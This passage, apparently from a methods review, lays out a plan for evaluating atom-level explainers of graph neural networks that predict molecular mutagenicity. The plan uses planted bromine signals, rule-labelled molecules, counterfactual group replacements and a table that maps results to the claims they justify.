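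Jacopin's 2026 study of rhyming couplets, described earlier, combines measurement and case studies well. Jacopin counted how often the rhyme changed with and without the intervention, which showed that the original finding hardly applied to the smaller models. Patel, Zhang and Hu's 2026 study of state and country capitals made the same kind of comparison and got a positive result.

*Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* compares the importance of each part of a molecule with the share it would get if importance were spread evenly. It also defines interpretability partly as the ability to find counterfactuals, meaning changes to the input that would alter the output. Chemists can change a molecule on a computer and rerun the model to check whether an explanation is correct. They can also make the changed molecule and test it in a laboratory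 to check whether the model's reason is chemically sound.

*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of research on drugs with several targets, warns against treating these kinds of evidence as interchangeable. It reports that researchers still rarely run experiments to confirm the biological mechanisms that GNN explainers suggest.

### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a team wants to show that its explainer, which scores every atom in a molecule, can explain GNNs trained to predict mutagenicity. The team first chooses the explainer's settings on separate data and writes down the claims it hopes to make.

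The study needs three kinds of data: real molecules labelled by known rules, Mutagenicity with a planted signal, and Mutagenicity unchanged. For the first kind, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) provide molecules and tasks in *B-XAIC Dataset*, and found limitations in the existing explainers they tested. The rules should include one that requires two chemical groups together and one that accepts either group.

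To plant the signal, the team removes every molecule that contains bromine, then replaces one hydrogen atom with bromine in some of the rest. In one version, it assigns labels by coin flip and gives bromine to all the positive molecules. In three others, it keeps the real labels and gives bromine to 50%, 70% or 90% of the mutagenic molecules and 50%, 30% or 10% of the harmless ones, respectively. Some of the altered molecules may no longer match their labels, but this doesn't matter for testing an explainer.

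#### Checking the models and scoring the explanations

The team trains five GNNs on each version from different random starting points. With coin-flip labels, a GNN with 95% accuracy must use the bromine. For the rule-labelled molecules, the team replaces each planted group and measures the change in output. If replacing a group has no effect, the team checks for redundancy by replacing groups together before deciding whether the GNN uses that group.

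The team scores the explanations by ROC area and by the share of importance assigned to the correct atoms. An average molecule in Mutagenicity has about 30 atoms, so a map that spreads importance evenly gives a single bromine atom about 3% of it. The team should also test existing explainers, its own explainer on an untrained GNN, and a baseline that highlights the rarest element in each molecule. The rarest-element baseline would find the bromine every time without using the GNN, so a high score on the coin-flip version is weak evidence by itself.

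The versions with real labels provide a better test. For each of the 15 GNNs, the team replaces the bromine with hydrogen and records the average change in log odds. A good explainer should give bromine more importance in the GNNs where this change is larger. The rarest-element baseline would fail this test because it highlights bromine equally in every GNN.

#### Moving from cases to counts

The team then trains a GNN on the unchanged Mutagenicity data and draws 30 test molecules at random, plus 30 that the GNN classified wrongly. It publishes the explanations for all 60, and two chemists inspect them separately and suggest hypotheses about the GNN. If a pattern occurs in 10% of molecules, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of missing it.

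Suppose the chemists suggest that the GNN uses nitro groups as evidence of mutagenicity. The team draws two sets of new molecules that contain a nitro group and that the GNN classifies as mutagenic: 200 in which the explainer ranks the nitro group first, and 200 in which it doesn't. In each molecule, the team replaces the nitro group with a carboxylic acid group and checks whether the GNN's log odds of mutagenicity fall by at least 1, a threshold it set beforehand. It also replaces another group of similar size, to control for the effect of altered molecules being unusual.

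The log odds might fall this far in 160 of the 200 molecules with a highlighted nitro group, in 40 of the 200 where the nitro group isn't highlighted, and rarely in the controls. The difference would be 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52 to 68. If the second count were 158 instead of 40, the GNN would still depend on nitro groups, but we could learn almost nothing from the explainer's highlights about when it does. We couldn't detect this problem by testing only the molecules with highlighted nitro groups.

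| Result | Claim it would justify |
|---|---|
| Accuracy well above all the baselines on rule-labelled molecules | The explainer can find groups like these in real molecules when the GNN uses them |
| Bromine's importance rises with its measured effect across the 15 GNNs | The explainer responds to how much a GNN relies on this one-atom signal |
| Both chemists find the random explanations sensible | The explanations are plausible to these chemists |
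| Replacing one nitro group lowers the output, and the control does not | The GNN used something about that group in that molecule |
| The log odds fall in 160 of 200 highlighted cases and 40 of 200 others | In this GNN, a highlighted nitro group matters in about 74–85% of such molecules, by the chosen threshold, and much more often than one that isn't highlighted |
| The same pattern holds for several groups and several GNNs | The explainer is useful for finding influential groups in GNNs and molecules of the kinds tested |
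| Laboratory tests show that replacing the group makes the molecules harmless | The group contributes to mutagenicity in those molecules, whether or not the explainer is correct about the GNN |
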